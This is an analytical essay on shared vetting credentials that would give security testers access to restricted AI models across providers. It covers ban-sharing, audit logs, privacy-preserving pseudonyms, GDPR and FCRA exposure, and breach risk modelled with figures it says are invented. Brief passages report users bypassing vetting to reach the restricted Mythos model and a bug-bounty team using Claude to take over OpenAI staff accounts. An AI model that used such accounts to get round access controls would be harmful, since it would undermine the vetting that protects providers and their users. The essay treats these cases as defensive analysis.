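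Wrongful bans would spread as quickly as justified ones. Suppose five providers share 1,000 vetted firms, and each wrongly bans one firm in 200 every year, independently of the others. About 25 firms a year would be wrongly banned by at least one provider. Nearly all of them would still have access to the other four if bans stayed local, but they would lose access to all five if bans spread automatically. If 5 of the 1,000 firms were malicious and providers caught all of them, about 25 of the roughly 30 firms locked out everywhere would be innocent.

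The figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on wrongful bans outnumbering malicious firms. That seems plausible among firms that have already passed vetting, because attackers should be rare and security testers' ordinary work looks like an attack. The problem is worse because providers' rules differ. A firm that built an unregistered product on Claude would break Anthropic's terms, and another provider that saw only the word "banned" couldn't tell this from an attempted intrusion.

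Passing on a warning avoids most of these problems, as long as the warning gives a reason. Existing standards only partly support this. RISC's message about a disabled account lists two reasons, hijacking and bulk account creation, and neither describes a vetted tester who attacked the wrong network. CAEP's risk alert can include a reason, but one company may rate a risk "high" that another would rate "medium". Providers would have to agree on a short list of breaches and the evidence that should accompany each.

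Warnings are still too slow for the worst cases, so a mixture is probably best. Every provider should automatically withdraw a credential when its key is stolen or its holder's employment ends, because these are facts that mean the same thing to all of them. For a few grave breaches, such as attacking a system without its owner's permission, one provider's finding could suspend the credential at the others for perhaps 72 hours. Each would review the evidence in that time, and the hold would lapse unless that provider extended it. A wrongly accused firm could lose three days of work, which is serious in the middle of a contract but survivable. For everything else, a provider would send a warning and the others would decide what to do.

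Providers would have to receive corrections as reliably as accusations. RISC has a message for a restored account, but a provider whose connection was paused could miss it and keep refusing a firm that everyone else had cleared. Providers should recheck the status list each time they renew a ban. The W3C standard doesn't allow an issuer to undo a revocation, so the issuer should only suspend the credential until any appeal is over. If it revokes too early and the firm wins, the firm will need a new credential, and every provider will have to link that credential to the old account before work can resume.

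## Auditing use across providers and protecting privacy

To link a new credential to an old account, someone must keep a record of who held which credential and where they used it. An investigator would want the same record after an attack. But a record that covered several AI providers would also show that Maria's firm spent March looking for security flaws in one bank's payment servers, or that a biologist had switched from one vaccine candidate to another.

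Large customers already worry about what a single provider can see. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping customers' data on its flagship model. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relayed a report that some companies had since limited which models their staff could use and for which tasks. They feared that AI companies would train on their intellectual property, although Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't do this by default under enterprise contracts.

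AI companies want the records because some misuse becomes visible only over time. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in a later one, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone can also divide harmful work among several companies' models, so no single provider sees the whole pattern.

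### What an auditor needs

| Question | Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Who got access? | The credential and its scope | The issuer, and each provider that accepted it |
| On what evidence? | Identity documents, accreditations, reviewers' notes | The issuer or its identity vendor |
| When did the holder use it? | Sign-ins, sessions and keys | Each provider, for its own models |
| Who at the firm sent the request, and with whose permission? | Internal logs, the client's authorisation | The firm and its client |
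| What did the model produce? | Prompts and answers | The provider, or the customer's own cloud |
| What followed? | Warnings, bans, damage | The provider for warnings and bans, the victim for damage |

An auditor would therefore have to visit at least four organisations to reconstruct one incident, and some of the records might already be deleted. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum of 30 days for keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models, after which the company deletes them unless a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise. If a tester attacked a hospital on 20 March and the hospital noticed on 1 May, Anthropic would have deleted any unflagged prompts around 19 April. On consumer accounts, it keeps flagged chats for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven, so in the third year an investigator might learn that software had rated a conversation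 as dangerous but be unable to read it.

Auditing is harder still when customers insist on zero retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems would look for patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff would learn only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system that analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends any flags to the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic's staff.

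Sending flags to the customer makes sense when a thief has stolen a bank's login, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It would be nearly useless against a front company, because the flags would go to the managers responsible for the misuse. Anthropic's real-time classifiers would still run, but they only judge requests as they arrive.

Both systems can link a customer's activity over time, and Anthropic's can also link different accounts, but neither company has announced a way to link this activity to activity at the other. If OpenAI wanted to warn Anthropic about a customer with zero retention, it could pass on little more than "cyber, high severity". OpenAI lets customers share the underlying content to appeal or help an investigation. A shared scheme could require credential holders to share it when there is good evidence of a serious breach, and suspend those who refuse.

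### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

An auditor also needs to know that nobody edited the records after something went wrong. Chew's KYR-Bio prototype links its audit entries with hashes, but no outside body keeps a copy of the latest hash. Whoever controls the log could therefore change an old entry and recompute every later hash.

The web solved a similar problem with Certificate Transparency. In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer of web certificates, and signed hundreds of false ones, including one for Google that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Google had no way to see that DigiNotar had issued a certificate in its name. Its engineers then designed a system of public logs, which works roughly like this:

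1. The issuer sends each new certificate to several logs, run by different organisations.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours.
3. The log hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until it has a single hash, the root. It signs and publishes the root. Any change to an old entry would change the root.
4. Chrome and other major browsers reject a certificate that lacks these promises.
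5. Website owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

This arrangement of hashes, called a Merkle tree, keeps proofs short. Thirty hashes, less than a kilobyte of data, are enough to prove that a log with a billion entries contains a particular certificate. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. A dishonest log operator could still show different versions to different people, so the people monitoring the log need to compare the signed roots they have received.

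Issuers of AI credentials could log each credential they sign and each change to its status, and providers could refuse any credential without proof that it was in the log. But a public log would give spies a list of security testers. The issuer could publish salted hashes instead of names, but then Maria couldn't recognise a false credential in her own name, and the web's logs are useful because they allow that kind of check. WhatsApp has a similar problem with its log of users' encryption keys, so it files each user under a scrambled label. An issuer could do the same and give Maria the means to find her own label.

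Records of use are harder to keep complete than certificate logs. A browser can refuse an unlogged certificate, but nobody outside a provider would know if it had left an embarrassing session out of its log. Signed receipts for each session would help honest credential holders prove what they had done, but an attacker would be unlikely to report a missing session. An auditor could compare the log with billing records, which the provider already has reason to keep complete.

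### What AI companies already tell one another

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, agreed to exchange some safety information voluntarily. The members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as "potential threat actors" and technical signs of an attack; and worrying new capabilities.

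The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported in February 2026 that members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. Two months later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that three members were also using the Forum to detect competitors who harvest a model's answers in breach of its terms. This is closer to sharing information about customers, because the companies are looking for particular users' behaviour.

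The Forum hasn't published the agreement, and its public descriptions don't establish whether members may exchange users' names. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists "threat actor profiling" as a permitted use of shared information. A profile of a hacking group could well contain account names, so the agreement may allow members to exchange some names.

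But the Forum defines threats as attempts to manipulate AI models or access them without authorisation. The agreement's published definitions therefore seem to exclude a vetted tester who uses legitimate access to break into a hospital, unless the tester also uses a jailbreak. This is the kind of misuse that matters most for a shared credential. Companies that make synthetic DNA have the same gap. Chew cites research by the think tank RAND arguing that they lack a way to tell one another about suspicious customers.

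The Forum would still be well suited to host warnings about credential holders, since it has built secure channels with antitrust safeguards and plans to try sharing with non-members. It would need a new category for misuse by authorised users, with rules on what a warning must contain. Its 2026 brief recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reports to governments. Companies would share less if every warning could trigger a legal duty to report, and for the same reason a government issuer might receive fewer warnings than an independent one.

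### How others could link a holder's accounts

Federated login and live status checks show an issuer where a holder uses a credential. Even without them, providers can link Maria's accounts by comparing records, because each copy of an ordinary credential contains the same issuer signature, public key for Maria and position in the status list. Selective disclosure can hide her name while leaving all three visible. Chew's prototype has this weakness too, because a researcher presents the same pseudonym and key to every service.

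Pairwise pseudonyms give Maria a different identifier at each provider. OpenID Connect already supports them, and an issuer can compute one as

pseudonym = hash(provider's domain, Maria's internal number, issuer's secret)

Anthropic would see the same pseudonym each time a user returned, so it could ban her, but OpenAI would see a different one and couldn't match the two. Only the issuer could match them, because it has the secret that links them. An investigation involving several providers would have to go through the issuer, which would add perhaps a day and let the issuer refuse.

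Pseudonyms don't help if the rest of the credential stays the same, because its signature and key can still be matched. To prevent this, an issuer can sign a batch of, say, 50 copies for Maria, each with its own key, salts and status position, and her wallet can use a different copy each time. This takes little storage. Fifty copies for each of 20,000 testers would need a million positions on the status list, or 125 kilobytes before compression. To withdraw the credential, however, the issuer must mark all 50 copies at once, and anyone watching the list could guess that positions that changed together belonged to one person. The issuer must also record who received each copy so that use can be traced, and investigators again depend on the issuer.

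Zero-knowledge proofs protect privacy the most. Maria's wallet would prove that it held a valid credential from a trusted issuer with the claim "authorised tester", without showing the credential or its signature. Two such proofs share nothing that could be matched, so an issuer and a provider couldn't identify her from the proofs even if they pooled their records.

On its own, this would be a poor fit for elevated access, because a provider that banned Maria couldn't recognise her when she came back. The wallet could give her a fixed pseudonym at each provider, which would let providers enforce bans but wouldn't let investigators follow her between companies. To allow that, the wallet would have to attach her encrypted identity, and an independent body would hold the decryption key. That body could unmask every holder, so holders would have to trust it instead of the issuer. The wallet would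 also have to prove that the credential hadn't been revoked, without revealing the credential's position in the list, which takes more computing and more complicated software.

| Method | Can two providers match a holder? | Can the issuer and a provider? | How would investigators trace the holder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary credential | Yes | Yes | Compare providers' records |
| Pairwise pseudonyms | Not by identifier | Yes | Ask the issuer |
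| Batch of single-use copies | Not by signature or key | Yes | Ask the issuer |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | No | Only through an added way to unmask holders |

All of these methods fail if Maria signs up everywhere with the same work email address or payment card. They matter less for firms, because no provider is likely to give an exploit-writing model to an anonymous company. They would help individual employees more, as well as independent researchers whose issuer had already checked them against sanctions lists. Pairwise pseudonyms combined with batches seem the best compromise for both groups, since they prevent casual matching but let one accountable body reverse the pseudonyms.

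### The IDScan breach

Hackers can obtain and sell the documents people submit for identity checks. Krebs (2026) reported on 1 September, in *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses*, that a dark-web service called Nexus was selling scans of identity documents from the United States and Canada. Its operator claimed to have more than 153 million driver's licences, 10 million identity cards, 3 million travel or international documents and at least 579,000 medical cards. The operator had offered Krebs' own licence as a free sample.

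The scans came from IDScan, a Louisiana company whose customers include bars, car rental firms and cannabis shops. Staff scan a visitor's ID at the door, and IDScan stores the scan in its cloud. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the breach in a notice dated 4 September but told search engines not to index the page.

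IDScan gave a much lower estimate, telling the Illinois attorney general that the breach affected 13 to 15 million people and that the hackers had access from at least 1 April to 2 September (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). Both figures could be right if the average person appears ten to twelve times, which is conceivable because IDScan may scan the same person on many outings. When Krebs ran a blank search, Nexus returned about 11.5 million pages with roughly 15 results each. That supports the seller's count of records but doesn't establish how many people they describe. IDScan's estimate is also weak evidence, because the company hadn't seen all the stolen data and didn't explain its method.

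In November, six members of Congress wrote to several identity verification companies about their security. Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* that the stolen scans included ultraviolet and infrared images, which could help a forger reproduce features that ordinary photographs miss. She also cited Krebs' finding that more than two dozen verification companies store scanned IDs, often by default, and often charge customers extra not to store them.

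A shared credential would reduce the number of companies that need a copy of Maria's passport, but would make the issuer's collection more valuable to steal. The simplest protection is for the issuer to delete the image soon after the check. An auditor could no longer re-examine the passport, so the issuer should keep a record of the document type, the tests it passed, the date and the reviewer. If a reviewer turned out to be careless, the issuer could use these records to find everyone that reviewer had approved and ask them to show their documents again.

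### European data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, and it can apply to an American issuer that offers credentials to people in Europe. It would cover the names and sign-in records of a testing firm's testers, but mostly not the firm's registration number or CREST accreditation, because it doesn't protect companies as such.

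An issuer needs a legal ground for using this information. Consent is a weak ground because people must give it freely, and a tester who would otherwise lose the tools of her job can't easily refuse. A "legitimate interest" is more promising, since the regulation lists fraud prevention and network security as examples. The issuer must still show that it needs the data and that its interest outweighs the credential holder's. It could probably justify a record of who has a valid credential, but a permanent central record of every session would be much harder to justify. If it uses software to compare a selfie with a passport photo, it also handles biometric data, which usually requires explicit consent or another specific exemption.

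Pseudonyms would reduce these duties for only some participants. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the person. It remains personal data for whoever can reverse the pseudonym, which here would be the issuer. A provider that bills Maria knows who she is anyway.

Shared warnings face stricter rules. The GDPR tightly restricts private databases of criminal offences, and this restriction could cover a note that a named tester broke into a hospital. Dutch companies, for example, need a permit from the data protection authority to share a blacklist containing such information. A provider that received a warning about Maria would normally have to tell her within a month, unless telling her would seriously impair the purpose of the warning.

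People also have some protection against purely automated decisions with serious effects. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a German credit agency could itself be making such a decision when it calculated a score that lenders relied on heavily. By the same reasoning, if an issuer's software marked Maria as high risk and five providers automatically shut her out, the issuer might be responsible for the decision. A human review before any long suspension would therefore be fair and legally useful.

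Holders can sometimes demand that an issuer erase their data. The issuer can comply even if nobody can edit the log, as long as the log contains only salted hashes. It deletes the salt and the original record but leaves the hash in the log, so the log's proofs still work and nobody can connect the hash to a person.

### Whether an issuer would be a credit bureau

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but it does regulate organisations that report on individuals. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers much more than credit, defines a consumer reporting agency as an organisation that regularly assembles or evaluates information about individuals to supply reports to others, for a fee or on a "cooperative nonprofit basis". Non-profit status would therefore not exempt an industry body from the Act.

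The report must also bear on something like the person's character, reputation or personal characteristics, and help decide whether they qualify for credit, insurance, a job or certain other transactions they have initiated. Competing American banks already share information under these rules by reporting misused accounts to ChexSystems, a consumer reporting agency, and checking its records before opening an account for someone new. A body that collected AI companies' warnings about independent researchers and passed them to other providers would look rather similar.

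An issuer could fall outside the Act for several reasons. The Act covers reports on individuals, so a credential about a company wouldn't normally count. Confirming someone's identity may reveal too little about their character to count either. It is also unclear whether the Act covers professional access to an AI model, since much of the Act concerns people acting for personal or household purposes. A report that a testing firm used to decide whom to hire would be much less certain to fall outside the Act, which expressly covers employment.

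The Act also exempts reports that cover only the sender's own dealings with the person. Anthropic could tell OpenAI what it had seen a researcher do without becoming a reporting agency, but a central body that pooled the warnings of five companies couldn't rely on that exemption. American law therefore gives providers a reason to send warnings directly to one another.

An agency under the Act must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, show people their files, and generally investigate disputes within 30 days. A provider that refused someone because of a report would have to tell them and name the agency. People can sue, and wilful violations carry statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 per person.

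That duty of accuracy would be hard to meet if providers pooled their bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, so a little over a tenth of appeals succeeded. Most of those accounts had presumably never been vetted, and the rate for vetted users could be very different. But a central body that passed on bans without checking them would also pass on the mistaken ones, and each mistaken report could lead to a lawsuit.

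### Three ways to look across providers

With a central log, every provider would report each use of a credential to one body, including the time, the model and perhaps the category of work. This is the closest equivalent to the DEA's ARCOS database, which can add up a pharmacy's purchases from several suppliers. The log could show that the same holder had moved from one model to another within an hour, even if neither provider had found anything suspicious. That probably wouldn't reveal much, since honest testers switch models all the time. Adding prompts would make the log far more informative, but would also turn it into a catalogue of unpatched flaws in hundreds of companies. Even without prompts, it would show which customers were moving to a competitor.

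The second design leaves the logs with the providers, which open them only for cause. If Anthropic confirmed that a holder had attacked a hospital, it would ask the other providers to preserve their records on that holder, and an independent auditor would search them. This exposes very little about anyone else, but it can only be used after someone has found part of the misuse. Providers would have to act on a preservation request within hours if possible, since unflagged prompts might be a few days from deletion.

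Private matching, the third design, lets providers find out which holders they have both flagged without showing each other the rest of their lists. Exchanging unsalted hashes of firms' names wouldn't be safe, because each company could guess what the other had hashed. A standard method uses two secret numbers:

1. Both companies convert each flagged holder's identifier *x* into a number *H(x)* in a mathematical group where secret exponents are infeasible to recover.
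2. Anthropic raises each of its numbers to a secret power *a* and sends the results to OpenAI. OpenAI does the same with its own list and a secret power *b*.
3. Each company raises the numbers it has received to its own secret power and returns them.
4. The order of the powers makes no difference, so a holder on both lists produces the same value, *H(x)*<sup>*ab*</sup>, each time. All the other values look random.

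Providers need a common identifier to compare lists of users they have flagged, but pairwise pseudonyms are meant to prevent them from having one. They could ask the issuer to convert the pseudonyms, but the issuer would then learn whom each provider had flagged. A dishonest provider could also submit its entire customer list to find out which of its customers a rival had flagged. Limiting the size of each list would reduce that risk.

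Matching also finds only people whom at least two providers have already noticed. Suppose two providers share 1,000 holders, and each puts a tenth of the innocent ones on a private watch list because of weak warnings. If their mistakes are independent, about 190 innocent holders will be on at least one list but only about 10 on both, so reviewers have far fewer cases to examine. In practice there would be more than 10 false matches, because honest exploit writers tend to look suspicious to both providers. Matching would also miss many attackers. If an attacker who splits the work has a 60% chance of getting onto each list, matching will catch that attacker only 36% of the time.

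| Design | What it can detect | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Central log | Sequences of use across providers, including unflagged use | Every holder's activity and every provider's customers, to one body and anyone who breaches it |
| Provider-held logs opened for cause | The extent of misuse that somebody has already found | The suspect's records, to an auditor |
| Private matching | Holders whom two or more providers suspect | The matches, and roughly how many holders each provider has flagged |

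Opening provider-held logs for cause is the most sensible place to start, because it relies on records that providers already keep. Private matching would be a reasonable addition for the most serious misuse, as long as a match led to human review and never directly to a ban. The case for a central log is weak until someone finds a measure of model use that tracks danger as well as a count of tablets does.

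A rule that logs may be opened only for cause also requires a check on the people who open them. A provider could invent a suspicion to read the logs of a rival's customer, so an independent person should approve each request and record it in a tamper-evident log. After the investigation, the credential holder could learn who read their logs and why.

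## What happens if a shared credential is compromised

Session logs can show that somebody used Maria's credential to attack a hospital, but not always who did. Maria may have done it herself, or a thief may have taken over her account. "Maria" could also be an impostor who fooled the reviewer, or a name invented by someone who broke into the issuer's systems. All four failures give an attacker access to restricted models, but the number of models and false users involved varies greatly.

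### Four failures and how far each reaches

| Failure | How many bad users it creates | Reach with separate approvals | Reach with a shared credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief takes over a holder's account | One | Usually one provider | One provider, or all of them if the thief controls the key or login they all accept |
| A real holder misuses access | One person or firm | Every provider that approved them | Every relying provider |
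| An impostor passes review | One per successful application | Each provider that made the mistake | Every relying provider |
| Someone breaches the issuer's signing key or review system | As many as the attacker wants | One provider, through its own approval system | Every relying provider |

Thieves already target AI accounts. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026) mentions that researchers found allegedly stolen logins for 20 million ChatGPT accounts online. A shared credential wouldn't necessarily make such thefts worse. If a thief steals Maria's signed-in Claude session, the thief gets access only to Claude, because OpenAI wouldn't accept anything in that session. But if the thief takes over her work login and her firm uses federated login, every provider that serves the firm is exposed.

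Vetting is least effective against a genuine professional who later takes a bribe or gives in to a threat. Sharing credentials adds less to this risk than it appears from the table, because a legitimate, accredited testing firm would probably have passed every provider's separate review anyway.

Only a breach of the issuer lets an attacker create approved users at will, since an impostor has to repeat the deception for each false identity. Someone with the issuer's signing key can write any name, nationality and scope into a credential, along with their own public key. They then pass the holder-binding check because they have the matching private key. An attacker who gets into the review system doesn't need to steal the signing key, because the issuer will sign whatever the system lists as approved.

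### Misuse of restricted access in 2026

In the clearest public case of 2026, unauthorized users reached a restricted model without a false credential. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it limited access to about 40 companies. A handful of people in a private chat group reached the model the same day, partly through access that one of them had as a contractor for Anthropic. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the group had used the model continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

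The contractor was a real insider, but nobody had vetted the rest of the group for Mythos. The group bypassed the vetting rather than using deception to pass it, so a shared credential would have stopped them only if every route to the model, including contractors' systems, had required one. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. He also concluded that China must already have got in. The incident is weak evidence for that, since it shows only that one group found a way in.

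A provider that issued credentials for its rivals to accept would be a target too. Waqas (2026), in *Cybersecurity Startup Uses Claude AI to Hack OpenAI, Earns $6,500 Bug Bounty*, described how the security startup Hacktron AI, working under OpenAI's bug bounty, compromised OpenAI employees' accounts with Claude's help and reached an internal code repository. Taking over staff accounts would be a natural first step toward controlling the system that approves customers, though it isn't the same thing.

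### Three breaches of trusted signers

Official investigators have reconstructed three cases in which attackers gained the power to vouch for websites or people:

| Breach | What the attackers could sign | Known effect | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Certificates for any website | 531 false certificates and roughly 300,000 affected users | 32 days to notice the intrusion, and 40 more before a false Google certificate came to light |
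| SolarWinds campaign, 2020 | Logins at some of the victims | Nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies breached | At least nine months |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Logins to hosted email | More than 500 people at 22 organisations | At least six weeks for some mailboxes |

DigiNotar detected its intruder fairly quickly but failed to contain the damage. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report for the Dutch government, dates the break-in to 17 June 2011 and the first false certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had dealt with the problem. But it had missed a false certificate for Google, and the spying on people in Iran went on for weeks. The figure of 300,000 users is rough because it counts internet addresses, which several people can share.

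The investigators could never complete the list of false certificates because DigiNotar kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs. The intruder could also have made certificates that looked like genuine ones, so nobody could safely trust anything those servers had issued, including certificates for the Dutch government. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* describes the effect on public services and reports that DigiNotar's certificate business was effectively finished. An issuer of AI credentials in the same position would have to cancel the credentials of every honest tester it had approved.

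The SolarWinds campaign involved a narrower kind of forgery. SolarWinds made network-management software that many US agencies used. Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the company's network as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), although an earlier GAO account says September 2019. The attackers hid code in the company's software updates and used it to enter customers' networks. At some customers, they then gained control of the system that signs employees' logins, which let them pose as anyone who worked there. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* dates the wider campaign from at least March 2020, and the public learned of it that December.

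Federated login would expose AI providers to this kind of attack. An intruder who controlled the login server at Maria's firm could log in to the providers as any of the forty testers. The intruder couldn't invent a second testing firm, however, because the server can authenticate only its own users.

Microsoft's case is closest to the theft of a credential issuer's key. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, Microsoft created the stolen key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but its systems still accepted it two years later. The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but because of another flaw it also opened business and government email. Attackers linked to China used it to take about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

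The State Department's security team noticed unusual access to the department's mail on 15 June 2023, helped by an alert that relied on logs Microsoft sold as a premium extra. Microsoft didn't discover until 26 June that someone was signing false logins with its key. When the Board reported in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the attackers had obtained the key.

AI providers that relied on an outside issuer would be in the State Department's position, because a thief with a copied key can sign credentials on any computer. The issuer's own records may look normal while the false users appear only in the providers' logs. These precedents also suggest that fast revocation has limited value, since a status list that updates every five minutes doesn't help during the weeks or months before anyone notices the theft.

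### One shared review against four separate ones

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often impostors pass their reviews, so the figures below are invented to show how the trade-off works. Suppose four providers each wrongly admit an impostor 5% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. An impostor who applies to all four has these chances:

at least one provider: 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup> = 18.5%

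all four providers: 0.05<sup>4</sup> = 0.0006%

Suppose a single, more accurate review replaces the four and is wrong only 2% of the time. It can be more accurate because the effort the four providers put into duplicating each other's work can go into one careful check. But when it makes a mistake, it gives access to all four models.

| What the attacker needs | Chance with four separate reviews | Chance with one shared review |
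|---|---|---|
| Any one model | 18.5% | 2% |
| Any two models | 1.4% | 2% |
| All four models | 0.0006% | 2% |

The gap is wider with four providers than in the earlier example with two. If one capable model is enough to do the harm, even a shared reviewer who is wrong 15% of the time would be better than separate reviews, which give the impostor four chances. If the harm requires all four models, sharing is about 3,200 times worse, because four independent reviews would almost never all be wrong.

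Most real harms probably fall in between, with each additional model adding some harm. On average, an impostor gets into 0.2 models under separate review and 0.08 under shared review, so sharing would still be better if harm grew in proportion to the number of models. Sharing does worse only if access to all four models causes at least nine times as much harm as access to one, because separate reviews let an impostor into at least one model about nine times as often.

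Attackers sometimes combine models. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack in February 2026. But the attack reportedly succeeded against devices with weak passwords and no second authentication factor, so it doesn't show that combining the services made much difference.

One strong model is probably enough for most exploit writing. A criminal who already has a working exploit from Mythos has little need for GPT-6 Cyber. Access to more models would mainly help the criminal split the work to avoid detection, or continue after a ban. That could double or triple the harm, but a ninefold increase seems unlikely unless the models have very different abilities. Such an increase is easier to imagine in biology, where one specialised tool might design a protein and another predict how it behaves.

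The calculation also assumes one attempt. If an attacker could apply to the shared issuer ten times under different names, with independent results, the chance of passing at least once would be 18.3%, almost the same as from applying once to each of the four providers. The shared issuer therefore has to recognise repeat applicants, even under different names.

### Adding a breach of the issuer

A shared issuer can also fail for everyone at once. Suppose 50 impostors apply each year. Separate reviews would let about nine of them into at least one model, while the shared review would let in one. Then suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody breaches the issuer and creates 500 false users, close to the number of false certificates that investigators identified at DigiNotar. This adds five false users in an average year:

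separate reviews: 50 × 18.5% ≈ 9.3

shared review: (50 × 2%) + (1% × 500) = 6

Sharing still lets in fewer false users than separate review, but its advantage has shrunk from about nine to one to about three to two. If the annual chance of a breach were higher than about 1.7%, sharing would let in more. Sharing would add the issuer as a target for attackers. They could also breach a provider's own approval system, but that risk hardly affects the comparison because each provider would need such a system to switch access on even with sharing.

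An average is a poor measure of this risk. In 99 years out of 100, the issuer's security holds and sharing credentials looks excellent, but in the remaining year 500 false users gain access to every provider at once. One group with 500 accounts would still be less harmful than 500 separate attackers, because the extra accounts would mostly replace ones that providers had closed. This would not hold if the group sold the extra accounts.

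### Shared vendors and repeated mistakes

The figure of 0.0006% holds only if reviewers make mistakes independently, and real reviewers don't. An impostor who has paid for a convincing forged passport and a false client reference will send them to every provider. If these documents fool one reviewer, they are more likely to fool the next.

Anthropic and OpenAI also share an identity vendor, Persona. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a rollout of checks on both individuals and businesses, so the two companies may eventually share checks on businesses too. Anthropic's cyber programme probably uses Persona already, since it asks individuals for the same kind of photo ID and selfie.

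Suppose that in 4% of cases an impostor's documents are good enough to fool all four providers, and that the providers' other mistakes are independent. Each provider still admits 5% of impostors overall. Because the reviewers tend to fail together, an impostor's chance of getting into at least one provider falls from 18.5% to 7.9%, but the chance of getting into all four rises from 0.0006% to 4%. Separate review then offers little protection against an attacker who wants every model, even though honest applicants still have to apply four times.

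A shared review that was wrong 2% of the time would now be safer by either measure. One that was wrong 5% of the time would still be better at keeping impostors out altogether (5% against 7.9%) but slightly worse at keeping them from getting access to everything (5% against 4%). However, if the issuer also hired Persona, documents that get past Persona 4% of the time would get past the issuer too, unless it had another check that could catch them.

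Those figures probably overstate the overlap between Anthropic and OpenAI, because each company still judges an applicant's skills and purpose itself. Companies that share a vendor may also use different settings, as one may pay for stricter checks than another. The evidence covers only two companies, fewer than the four in the example.

A breach of Persona would be more serious than a good forgery, because an intruder who could change its results might mark false applicants as verified at both companies. The companies approve applicants separately, but they already share this weak point.

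Biometric Update reported that OpenAI lets each ID document verify only one organisation in 90 days. This slows down anyone trying to register several shell companies with one passport. The limit doesn't apply at other providers, so the same passport could support one false firm at OpenAI and another at Anthropic in the same week. A shared issuer would receive both applications and could ask why one person ran two unrelated firms.

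### What each defence can stop

| Defence | Stolen account | Misuse by a real holder | Impostor | Issuer breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys | Strong | None | None | None |
| Local checks by each provider | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Usage monitoring | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Narrow scopes | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Only if providers also restrict the issuer's key |
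| Several issuers | None | None | Mixed | Limit the reach, if each has its own field |
| Split signing authority | None | None | None | Strong against a stolen key, weak against a breached review system |

Hardware keys protect well against stolen logins. They also make hijacked accounts much harder to resell, as the FIDO Alliance points out. But they don't stop impostors, who can buy their own keys. OpenAI's discounted price for two is $68, according to Axios. The process for replacing lost keys then becomes the easier target, because a thief who can't copy a key may try to persuade a help desk to register a new one in the owner's name. When OpenAI announced its rule for individuals, it allowed organisations to attest instead that their single sign-on resists phishing. A second provider would have to decide whether to trust that attestation.

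Local checks restore some of the independence that providers lose by sharing a credential. Suppose each provider makes a brief check of its own, such as calling the firm's registered number, and catches half the impostors who passed the shared review. If these checks are independent, an impostor's chance of getting into all four providers falls from 2% to 0.125%, but the chance of getting into at least one falls only to 1.9%. Local checks are therefore most useful when the main concern is an impostor gaining access to several providers at once, and each provider could reserve them for its riskiest tier.

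Usage monitoring is the only defence that could detect all four failures, because it tracks what an account does rather than how its user got in. The State Department's experience is encouraging. In June 2023, its security team investigated an alert that had raised false alarms before, even though the activity could have passed for normal. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies provide basic audit logs by default at no extra charge. AI providers already see their own traffic, except from customers with zero retention. But their job is harder than the State Department's because an honest tester's requests look much like an attacker's. An alert after the first exploit may also come too late to stop the attack.

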